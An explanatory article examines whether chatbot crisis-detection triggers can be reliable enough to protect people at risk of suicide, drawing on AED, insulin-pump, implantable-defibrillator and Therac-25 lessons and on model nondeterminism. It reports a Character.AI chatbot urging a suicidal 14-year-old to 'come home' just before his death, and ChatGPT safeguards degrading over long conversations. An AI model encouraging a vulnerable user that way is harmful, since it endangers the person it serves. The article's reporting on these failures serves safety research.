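# Can automated safety responses be reliable enough for life-or-death clinical decisions?

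## What an automated safety response is, and what "deterministic" can mean

An automated safety response is the action a computer system takes when it detects signs that a person is in danger. Medicine has used such responses for decades. An implanted defibrillator, for example, delivers a shock when it detects a lethal heart rhythm, without waiting for a doctor's approval. Their use in chatbots is more recent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, in which three in ten adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Some of these people are thinking about suicide.

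A chatbot's usual safety response is a message with the number of a crisis line, such as 988, the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Some systems stop the conversation, show a banner outside it or alert a relative. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the main AI companies' published policies as of February 2026. Most pointed users to crisis resources but differed over whether the chatbot should keep talking. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect the user to crisis resources and end the exchange there, while OpenAI's ChatGPT also offered calming exercises.

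### From a hint to help

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, talked with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users converse with fictional characters. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that in their last exchange, the chatbot urged him to come home to it as soon as possible. He answered, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The chatbot replied, "please do my sweet king." He died by suicide moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia (2025), who sued the company, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that he had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult.

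His question doesn't mention death. On its own, it could come from a boy about to catch a bus, and only what he had confided earlier makes it a warning. For an automated response to help him, five steps would have had to succeed in order. The software must detect the signal, here by connecting the question with earlier messages, decide that the signal is strong enough to call for a response, and act. The action must then reach a person who can assess the danger, and that person's help must come in time. The trigger is the part of the system that detects the signal and decides whether a safety response is needed. The handover is the passage from software to a human helper.

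OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a safety response that involves automated monitoring, human reviewers and a friend or relative of the user. The feature is optional, and an adult user names the contact in advance. Automated monitoring checks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short email, text message or app notification that includes none of the conversation. Any help from the contact then depends on their reading the message and knowing what to do.

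Each link can fail separately. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) pointed out that the software has nobody to notify if a user has never set up the feature. Neither the reporter nor several other users NPR asked had ever seen a prompt to set it up. Detection is hard because the evidence may be spread across several conversations, each harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) therefore introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that the model can consult for a limited time.

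A safety response can also fail after the system has detected the danger and acted on it. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her parents or her therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line at least once. NPR reported that it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line, and no trained person is known to have learned of the danger.

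Saltz and Leibowicz describe the Goldberg-Huxley pathway to care, a psychiatric model that long predates chatbots. In this model, people move from distress to treatment through successive filters: someone must recognise the problem, the sufferer must disclose it, a referral must follow and care must be accessible. People drop out at every filter because of cost, waiting lists, shame or fear of being hospitalised against their will. An automated response adds software to the front of this pathway but leaves the later filters in place.

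### Three properties under one word

Engineers and clinicians who want certainty from such a system often ask for it to be "deterministic". The word tends to merge three properties.

In computing, "deterministic" strictly means only repeatable, so that the same input gives the same output every time. A pocket calculator is repeatable, but chatbots in ordinary use are not, because they choose each next word partly at random. Somebody hoping to protect a person in crisis usually also wants guaranteed execution, which means that the action always follows once the trigger fires, and correctness, which means that the trigger fires whenever it should and only then.

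A one-line rule shows the difference: if a message contains the word "suicide", display the crisis line. The rule always gives the same result for the same message. Ordinary program code carries out the display, so the crisis line appears whenever the word does, short of a crash or an outage. But repeatable results and guaranteed execution don't make the rule accurate. It would have missed Setzer's question, and it would wrongly display the crisis line for a student's essay about Durkheim's sociology of suicide and for an employee who calls a reply to the boss "career suicide".

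A language model used in place of a keyword can also make the same mistakes every time. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to check 294 chatbot replies against four safety rules. One rule requires a crisis resource in any reply to a user in crisis. The researchers removed the randomness by setting the model to always pick the most likely next word, then ran the test three times, and no verdict changed. Of the 65 replies that contained the emergency numbers 988 or 911, the model marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a recognised resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55.

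The same team built an alternative in which fixed rules decide the outcome. A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the conversation, a plain text search for 988 or 911 answers a sixteenth, and the rules turn the sixteen answers into an outcome. The researchers proved seven properties of the rules with an automated solver and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of answers. The rules are about as deterministic as software gets, and they eliminated one kind of error: the system never flagged a reply as missing a crisis number when it contained 988 or 911. But the proof covers only the rules, so the outcome can still be wrong if the language model misreads the conversation. According to two clinicians' labels, 81 conversations needed no correction over crisis resources. The system raised a false alarm in 39 of them, compared with 23 when the language model decided alone.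 Each method missed 2 of the 13 conversations that did need a correction, too few cases to rank them on misses. The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of the 294 conversations, so at least one of them was wrong in the other 190.

Correctness also depends on a standard, and clinicians disagree about some cases. A trigger can't be more certain than the definition of a crisis that people give it. The two clinicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues agreed on the crisis-resource question in 80 of 94 cases before they settled their differences. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 71 to 77% agreement among its clinical experts on whether a given response was desirable.

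### Circuit-breaker rules

Guaranteed execution is the property developers can come closest to achieving, provided they put the action outside the language model. If the model has only learned to refer users to a crisis line, its training makes the referral likely but doesn't guarantee it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT at the time might correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

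A circuit-breaker rule removes this dependence. It is a fixed rule outside the language model that interrupts or overrides the model once a stated condition is met. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes one for a system called Anian. If Anian's safety layer rates the risk as moderate or high, the software switches the conversation from the normal reply route to an escalation route. Anian also rates risk from the user's voice, and a second fixed rule takes the higher of the text and voice ratings, so a calm tone cannot lower the rating of an alarming sentence. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement in Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. A separate classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) reads the user's text without access to the chatbot's workings, and a confirmed risk brings up a banner with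 crisis resources.

The name comes from the electrical device in a household fuse box. A circuit breaker measures the current in a wire and cuts the supply when the current is too high. It deserves trust for reasons that go beyond its simplicity. Current is the very quantity that heats the wire, the device measures it directly, and engineers know from the wire's thickness and insulation how much it can safely carry. (Researchers also use "circuit breakers" for an unrelated way of training models, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful output.)

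A chatbot's safety rule has to rely on an estimate of suicidal intent based on words, because no instrument can measure intent directly. There is also no known level of risk below which a person is safe. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. People labelled as low-risk may also act on thoughts they never voiced.

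The comparison also fails in another way. A breaker that trips needlessly does little harm because a wire without current is safe, but a conversation has no equivalent safe state. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot which cuts off a person in crisis may be abandoning that person, and that this can itself be a harm. The analogy therefore supports little beyond a claim about execution. Even a block that works every time doesn't help if the classifier passes a dangerous message as harmless. OpenAI described failures of this kind in its own systems, where content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was.

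### Counting a trigger's errors

Since correctness is a matter of degree, it needs numbers. Imagine that a trigger watches 100 people, of whom 10 are in crisis.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of people in the group who are in crisis, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the trigger flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The other two are missed detections. Specificity is the share of people not in crisis whom the trigger does not flag, here 81 of 90, or 90%. The other nine are false alarms.

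Most triggers estimate a level of risk and fire when it reaches a threshold that the designers chose. If the designers lower the threshold, the trigger might flag 9 of the 10 people in crisis, but also 27 of the other 90. Sensitivity would rise to 90% and specificity would fall to 70%, with no change in how well the software distinguishes the two groups. Changing the definition of a crisis can have the same effect as moving the threshold. When Lyu and colleagues revised their rules and questions, partly by narrowing what counted as acute distress, the specificity of their crisis signal rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, and its sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3%.

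Sensitivity and specificity each describe one column of the table, so neither depends directly on the base rate, but the share of flags that are real crises does. In the table, that share is 8 of 17. When crises are much rarer than one in ten, false alarms heavily outnumber correct flags.

### How many people are at risk

They are much rarer among chatbot users, though the number of people is large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

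ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the number affected at about 1.2 million a week. In August 2026 NPR applied the same share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. Adam Fry, who leads the ChatGPT consumer product, has since put weekly use at 1.2 billion, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI* (2026). If the share has held, that means 1.8 million people a week, and a trigger that missed 1% of them would miss 18,000.

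The share is the uncertain part. It dates from 2025, and NPR was still relying on it in September 2026. OpenAI called it a best estimate that could change materially, since small differences in how it measures such rare events have a large effect on the result. The detection system also makes errors. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful fraction of the dangerous conversations. A count of explicit indicators is also likely to miss people who only hint, as Setzer did in his last message. The figure covers people who show signs of planning or intent, most of whom will not go on to attempt suicide.

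### The arithmetic of the chain

For any one of these people, what matters is whether the whole chain holds. Its reliability is the product of the success rates of its steps:

P(help in time) = P(detect) × P(decide, given detection) × P(act, given the decision) × P(reach a person, given the action) × P(timely help, given that a person was reached)

Each rate after the first is measured only among the cases that got through the step before. The overall success rate is the product of these rates, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 59% overall. The overall rate can never exceed the lowest individual rate.

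Suppose 1,000 people are in crisis, with invented but plausible rates for each step. The software detects 800 of them and correctly judges 760 of those cases to be serious. A circuit-breaker rule acts in all 760. Half of these people, 380, reach someone able to help, and for 70% of them, 266, the help comes in time. That is about 27% of the original 1,000, even though the rule acted every time. If the rule had failed in 2% of cases, 261 people would have been helped in time, so guaranteed execution helps five more people. Raising the share who reach someone able to help from 50% to 60% would help another 53.

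The rates have to come from the same people, and such calculations often get this wrong. A crisis line's success rate among its callers is a poor guide to its success with people whom a chatbot has only told to call, because callers have already overcome their reluctance. Someone like Rottenberg, who hid her thoughts from everyone around her, may be easy for a chatbot to detect but unusually hard to bring to a human helper. Multiplying average rates from separate studies ignores such links between the rates and can give a result that is too high or too low.

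Designers can also add a second detector. In Ash, the chatbot itself is meant to respond to signs of risk, and the separate classifier is there in case it does not. If two detectors each miss 20% of crises and their failures are unrelated, only 4% of crises will be missed by both. But their failures are unlikely to be unrelated when both read the same words. If neither detects the risk in a phrase like "come home", the second adds no protection for the person who writes it.

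## Stating the tolerable failure rate: lessons from devices that already act alone

No set of detectors catches every crisis, so the people who build a safety response have to decide in advance how many misses they will accept. Cardiologists faced the same decision with the automated external defibrillator (AED), the machine in airports and gyms that reads a collapsed person's heart rhythm and determines whether to give a shock. The patient is unconscious and the bystander usually can't interpret a heart trace, so nobody on the scene can check the machine's result. In 1997 the American Heart Association (AHA) published numerical goals for AED accuracy, and researchers still measure the machines against them.

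### How a defibrillator decides to shock

An AED mainly treats ventricular fibrillation (VF), in which the heart's main pumping chambers quiver and move no blood. It also treats some forms of ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast rhythm that starts in the same chambers and can occur with or without a pulse. Survival from a VF arrest falls by 7 to 10% for every minute before the shock, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018), the US regulator's review of one AED family.

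Philips (2017), a manufacturer, describes its own procedure. The rescuer sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the pads pick up the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG). The AED measures the electrical impedance between the pads. A high value suggests poor contact, and a recorded voice tells the rescuer to press the pads down.

The AED then checks for interference. Chest compressions, a moving stretcher or a rescuer's touch can produce waves that look like a heart rhythm, but they also disturb the impedance and other electrical readings. If those readings change in step with the ECG and the interference is strong enough to hide the heart's signal, the AED interrupts its analysis and tells everyone to stop moving or touching the patient.

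The software then cuts the ECG into segments of 4.5 seconds and measures four features in each:

- Rate is the number of beats per minute.
- Conduction is the shape of the spike that each heartbeat produces. In a healthy heart the main chambers contract together, which makes the spike narrow and sharp.
- Stability is how closely successive waves resemble one another. In VF they hardly do.
- Amplitude is the height of the signal. Below 0.1 millivolts the software treats the segment as asystole, a flat line, and advises no shock.

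The heart rate required for a shock depends on conduction and stability. It is about 135 beats per minute for the most chaotic signals. For a steady rhythm with wide, slow waves, it starts at about 165 and rises as the waves sharpen. A fast rhythm with narrow spikes never qualifies, so an infant whose healthy heart is racing at 250 beats per minute gets no shock.

The AED charges only after it finds at least one shockable segment. If two non-shockable segments come first, it advises against a shock. It keeps reading the ECG after charging and disarms itself if the rhythm changes. Otherwise, a fully automatic model delivers the shock, while a semi-automatic one waits for the rescuer to press a flashing button.

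These fixed rules rest on human judgement. Philips collected more than 3,000 ECG segments and divided them at random into one set for designing the algorithm and another for validating it. Three cardiologists labelled every segment as shockable or not, and the majority decided. Most of their disagreements were about whether an AED should shock a particular kind of VT. Philips could have moved the boundary to catch more of the rhythms that the algorithm missed, but the algorithm would then have shocked more patients who should not be shocked. Philips chose to have it shock VF aggressively but be more cautious about VT that might come with a pulse.

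### A separate goal for each rhythm

The AHA set a separate tolerable failure rate for each type of rhythm, and the differences fit the harm that each error can do. A shock to a normally beating heart can itself cause VF, so an AED must withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. For rapid VT, where even cardiologists disagree about what to do, the AHA accepts a sensitivity of just over 75%. The goals also include minimum sample sizes and confidence limits, so that a manufacturer can't pass because of a few lucky recordings.

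Two sets of field data show how AEDs perform against these goals. The FDA reviewed recordings from rescues with Powerheart AEDs between 1999 and 2016. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) covers 285 cardiac arrests that the Paris Fire Brigade treated with a newer AED, which can also analyse the rhythm during chest compressions.

| Rhythm | Correct action | AHA goal | Powerheart, 1999–2016 | Paris |
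|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse (high-amplitude) VF | Shock | >90% | >93% of 1,035 | 94.9% of 692 |
| Rapid VT | Shock | >75% | >97% of 58 | No figure |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | >99% | 100% of 428 | 100% of 16 |
| Asystole | No shock | >95% | >99% of 1,969 | 99.7% of 619 |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | >95% | >96% of 965 | 99.3% of 1,085 |
| Fine (low-amplitude) VF | Disputed | Report only | 56% of 229 | No figure |

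The Paris figures probably overstate the AED's accuracy slightly. The study enrolled only patients for whom the AED had advised a shock at its first analysis, so it excluded anyone whose VF the AED missed at the outset. Some of the authors also work for the manufacturer. Of the 35 missed VF readings, 29 came while the software was analyzing the rhythm during chest compressions, and the other 6 came in the pause to confirm the rhythm. In children, *Automated external defibrillator* (2025) found 9 misses among 85 shockable rhythms and 3 false alarms among 1,515 others. Only 2 of the 9 misses were coarse VF.

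The AHA put rhythms that are hard to define clearly, such as fine VF, in an intermediate class for which manufacturers report their results without having to reach a target. AEDs catch only about half of these rhythms. Philips defends its caution by arguing that such a weak signal may be interference, and that some studies suggest these patients benefit from a minute or two of chest compressions before a shock. Designers of a suicide trigger could likewise set a target for explicit plans and publish results for ambiguous hints. But they could not use Philips's defense for missing hints, because someone who only hints may be in immediate danger, as Sewell Setzer was when he sent his last message.

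An AED also benefits from human screening, which its accuracy figures don't reflect. Its instructions restrict it to people who are unresponsive, are not breathing normally and have no pulse. In the Powerheart recordings, about 22% showed coarse VF or rapid VT. Among weekly ChatGPT users, the base rate is about 0.15%, on OpenAI's estimate. Among 100,000 such users, a trigger with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, roughly the level of a good AED, would correctly flag about 143 people and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At a base rate of 22%, the same accuracy would give about 27 correct flags for every false alarm.

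Accurate rhythm detection also does not guarantee a rescue. The FDA review lists 19 deaths reported with Powerheart AEDs between January 2014 and August 2016. According to the manufacturer's own investigations, the rescuer had not peeled the pads properly from their liner in 11 cases and had pressed the shock button before it began to flash in 5. The other 3 involved damaged speakers that left the rescuer without voice prompts. In older data from Boston's emergency services, summarised in the AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, operators caused slightly more than half of the 132 errors in 3,448 uses.

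Hardware fails too. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) reports more than 40 recalls since January 2011, affecting over 2 million AEDs. The agency extended its strictest form of review to batteries and pads, because a dead battery has the same result for the patient as a faulty algorithm. A tolerable failure rate for a chatbot would likewise have to cover every component it depends on.

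### Insulin pumps and the value of a cheap error

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a pump that delivers insulin and a sensor that continuously measures their glucose. Too much insulin lowers glucose, and *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) warns that low glucose lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures. The danger is greatest at night, when the body's defences are weaker, and a patient who has lost consciousness can't respond to an alarm.

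The simplest automated response is low-glucose suspend. When the sensor reading reaches a preset limit, the pump sounds an alarm. If the patient doesn't respond, the pump stops delivering insulin for up to two hours and then resumes at the programmed rate.

A predictive pump acts earlier. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, the MiniMed 640G stops insulin when glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above the patient's limit and the software forecasts a fall to about 20 mg/dL above it within 30 minutes. For a patient with a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump stops insulin when the current reading is 130 or less and the forecast is about 80.

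*Utility and precision evidence of technology* (2023), a systematic review, found 11 studies of the two methods with 1,130 participants, and 10 were randomised trials. Manufacturers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other support to three more. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, low-glucose suspend shortens the time patients spend with low glucose, especially at night. It also reduces moderate and severe episodes, particularly in people who no longer feel the early symptoms. Ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, has been infrequent.

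The pump's false alarms are tolerable because they do little harm. If the sensor is wrong, the patient goes without insulin for at most two hours, and the early studies found only mildly raised glucose afterwards. The designers limited the harm of an error in advance, which made the exact false-alarm rate less critical. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is a crisis banner that leaves the conversation open. Sending police to someone's home has no such time limit, and nothing automatically returns the situation to normal.

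### When waiting saved lives

An implantable defibrillator works inside the patient's chest without needing a bystander. It can deliver a shock or try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of small pulses meant to interrupt a fast rhythm. Because untreated ventricular fibrillation kills within minutes, doctors might expect the settings that treat soonest to be the safest.

Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that expectation in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients who were receiving the device as a precaution to one of three settings. The settings differed in the heart rate that triggered treatment and in how long the rhythm had to last first.

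| Heart rate (beats per minute) | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170–199 | Treat after 2.5 seconds | No treatment | Treat after 60 seconds |
| 200–249 | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 12 seconds |
| 250 or more | Treat after 1 second | Treat after 2.5 seconds | Treat after 2.5 seconds |

The main outcome was a patient's first inappropriate therapy, meaning pacing or a shock for a rhythm that did not require it. Over an average of 1.4 years, this occurred at about a fifth of the rate under conventional settings with the high-rate setting (hazard ratio 0.21) and about a quarter with the delayed one (hazard ratio 0.24).

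Deaths also fell. The hazard ratio for death from any cause was 0.45 with high-rate settings (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85) and 0.56 with delayed settings (0.30 to 1.02). The interval for delayed settings just includes 1, so the data are compatible with those settings not reducing deaths.

The mortality result deserves some caution because only 71 of the 1,500 patients died and the trial was designed mainly to measure inappropriate therapy. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the findings hypothesis-generating. It noted that patients on the slower settings also received fewer appropriate treatments without doing worse, which suggests that many of the slower VTs would have stopped on their own.

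A later analysis of the deaths, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter*, linked inappropriate therapy to 2.6 times the risk of dying. But it linked appropriate shocks to 6.3 times the risk, presumably because a heart that needs a shock is already failing. These associations can't establish that the therapy itself killed anyone. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence, though it rests on few deaths.

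In *AHA: Patients benefit with changes in ICD programming*, Stuart quotes Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic. Wilkoff concluded from the trial that doctors should favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", even though the device will then systematically miss some important arrhythmias.

The result can't supply a threshold for a chatbot, because a heart device can wait 60 seconds and measure the rhythm again, while a person who has typed a frightening sentence may close the window before a second check. But in both cases an unnecessary intervention can harm the person it is meant to protect, so a trigger that fires more readily needs testing before anyone calls it the cautious choice.

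### The Therac-25 and the missing interlock

Unlike the devices in MADIT-RIT, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from the Canadian company AECL, did not work as its designers intended. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, which caused deaths and serious injuries.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 had contained the same software error that later killed patients in Tyler, Texas. The error appeared only when an operator edited the treatment settings very quickly, so ordinary use seldom exposed it. *The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that limited the consequences. AECL removed such interlocks from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, so a single fault in the code could harm a patient.

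The repairs restored an independent safeguard. Leveson and Turner describe a new hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after a single pulse. The circuit measured the beam directly, so it worked regardless of what the software had computed.

A circuit-breaker rule around a chatbot follows the same principle, but its independence is easier to lose. If the rule fires only when the language model rates the risk as high, the safeguard fails whenever the model underestimates the risk. Medical engineering has a similar problem. Leveson's *The Therac-25: 30 Years Later* observes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups.

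Leveson and Turner found that most computer-related accidents came from flawed requirements, where designers had left something out or mishandled a situation that could arise, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. A chatbot rule that checks each message separately may work exactly as designed for years and still miss every person whose warning signs are spread over several conversations.

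### A yardstick from industry

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for factories have a general scale for tolerable failure. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, by their probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a function fails when it is needed in a dangerous situation. The table's bands come from a chart by PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments. The last column applies them to the 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week from the 2025 estimate.

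| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Misses among 1.2 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 12,000 to 120,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1,200 to 12,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 120 to 1,200 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 12 to 120 |

Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the harm they will accept. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, they need the tolerable rate of hazardous events, h, and the rate at which the safety function has to act, d:

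required probability of failure on demand = h / d

Suppose a counselling app meets 1,000 crises a year and its operators decide that at most 20 may go undetected. The highest acceptable probability of missing a crisis is then 20/1,000, or 0.02, which falls in SIL 1. If they accept only 5, it is 0.005, which falls in SIL 2. The limit has to be chosen by people who will be accountable for it, because the formula can't determine how many missed crises are acceptable.

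A trigger that misses 8% of crises has a probability of failure on demand of 0.08, near the weak end of SIL 1. The AHA's goal for AEDs allows almost 10% of coarse VF readings to be wrong, and the AED in Paris missed 5.1%, so both figures also fall in SIL 1. But an AED normally analyses the rhythm again after about two minutes of chest compressions, so a miss usually delays the shock rather than preventing it. A chatbot can catch a crisis it missed only if the person keeps writing and the next message is easier to interpret.

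The comparison is only a yardstick, because nobody certifies chatbots this way. IEC 61508 also covers how engineers plan, design and verify a system, so a good miss rate alone would not be enough for a SIL rating. The scale's "on demand" column is also meant for functions that rarely have to act, which Pepperl+Fuchs, another instrument maker, defines as no more than once a year. That may suit a single user, but the service as a whole faces crises all the time, and for continuous operation the standard uses dangerous failures per hour.

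With 1.2 million people a week, an 8% miss rate means 96,000 missed people, or about 570 an hour. SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years. The number is not a forecast of deaths, but it explains why a percentage that looks respectable for one device can look alarming to a company that serves a billion people. (How a developer could prove such a rate is a separate problem, which belongs with testing.)

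### Which conditions carry over

AEDs and insulin pumps can act alone because they measure a physical quantity closely tied to the danger, clinicians largely agree on what counts as dangerous, the treatment has a known effect, and the consequences of a false alarm are reasonably well understood. The next table compares these devices with two tasks for clinical software: blocking a prescription above a maximum dose, and inferring suicidal intent from text.

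| Condition | AED | Insulin pump | Drug-dose limit | Suicidal intent from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | Yes, the ECG | Yes, glucose, with some sensor error | Yes, the dose in the order | No, only words |
| Agreed definition of danger | Mostly, except for some VT | Yes, a limit set for the patient | Mostly, with exceptions for some patients | Only in part |
| Action with a known effect | Yes | Yes | Yes, it stops the order | Uncertain |
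| Known cost of a false alarm | Yes, possible harm to the heart | Yes, mildly high glucose | Largely, a delayed treatment | Poorly known |

A drug-dose limit works much like these devices. The prescribed dose is a number the software can read, and pharmacists can set a maximum for a given drug, age, weight and kidney function. A fixed rule can then stop every order that exceeds the maximum. The rule can still be wrong if a nurse enters a weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms, or if a patient who has grown tolerant of a drug needs more than the usual maximum. A clinician can correct either error, provided the software shows why it blocked the order and lets a qualified person override it.

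Suicidal intent does not meet the first condition at all, because the software has only words to go on. The gap on the definition is smaller than it looks, since cardiologists also disagree about some rhythms. But their disagreements fall mostly in one recognisable class, which the AHA could set aside. The clinicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues sometimes disagreed even about whether a chatbot's reply needed a correction about crisis resources.

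The tasks differ most on the third condition. A shock acts on the heart within seconds, and in the Powerheart data the first shock succeeded in 93% of 584 patients. A crisis number on a screen helps only if the person uses it, so a sensitivity target would be a poor indicator of how many people the safety response helps.

The devices still offer a usable method. The AHA could set its goals because it had first defined the rhythm types, and manufacturers could test against them because experts had labelled the recordings. A developer could similarly commit to flagging 92% of the conversations in which at least two of three clinicians see an explicit suicide plan. Outsiders could check that claim, but they couldn't check a promise to catch 92% of suicidal users, because no one has a way to count those users.

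## How consistently language models respond to a crisis on their own

A language model can respond differently to the same message each time, whereas an engineer who plays the same heart recording to a defibrillator twice can expect the same decision. Unless a fixed rule outside the model enforces a safety response, a person in crisis sees whatever text the model generates. Researchers have measured how much this text varies and how often it contains what the person needs.

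### Why the same message gets different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random, using these probabilities. Suppose the only candidates are "call" and "breathe", and "call" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "call" 73% of the time, and at 0.2 it does so 99.3% of the time. At zero, it skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score. Small differences can grow because the model uses each chosen token to compute the scores for the next one. A reply that starts with a breathing exercise may never mention the crisis line.

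Language models often give different responses to the same prompt, even at a temperature of zero, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

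The order in which the chip adds numbers changes with the traffic on the server. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with demand. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the group behind a program for running language models, adds that the batch size affects how the chip splits up long sums. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks. The answer a person receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

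Thinking Machines Lab's fix is batch-invariant inference, which replaces the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a company that sells AI code editing, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs without the fix. With it, every run matched, but the runs used about 34% more computing.

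This kind of repeatability is useful after something has gone wrong, because investigators can replay the exact conversation and engineers can check whether a fix changes the reply. It doesn't make the reply any better. It also holds only when the same model receives exactly the same input, and two people in danger will hardly ever type the same message.

Small differences in what a user types can change a model's advice. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health tool 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In some versions, the patient mentioned someone else's opinion, such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious. Among cases where doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses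 with such a remark and 3.3% without one. Nearly all of the shifted advice stayed within the acceptable range.

Developers also replace the model itself, sometimes without the user noticing. The people testing ChatGPT Health could not choose which version they used or keep it from changing. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson responded to an earlier study's criticisms by saying that the researchers had used an older ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. That may be true, but a correction can also make something else worse.

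*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) compared how accurately older and newer versions of four models rated the urgency of psychiatric cases. The newer Gemini Pro's overall accuracy was 25 percentage points higher, but it caught 3.6 points fewer emergencies. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate overall but caught 7.1 points more emergencies. These changes in emergency detection amount to only one or two of the 28 emergency cases per model, so they don't prove that any update was harmful, but they do show that better overall accuracy is no evidence of a better crisis response. Models can also become unavailable before anyone rechecks them. When the researchers tried to repeat some failed trials in August 2026, the service they had used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

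### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

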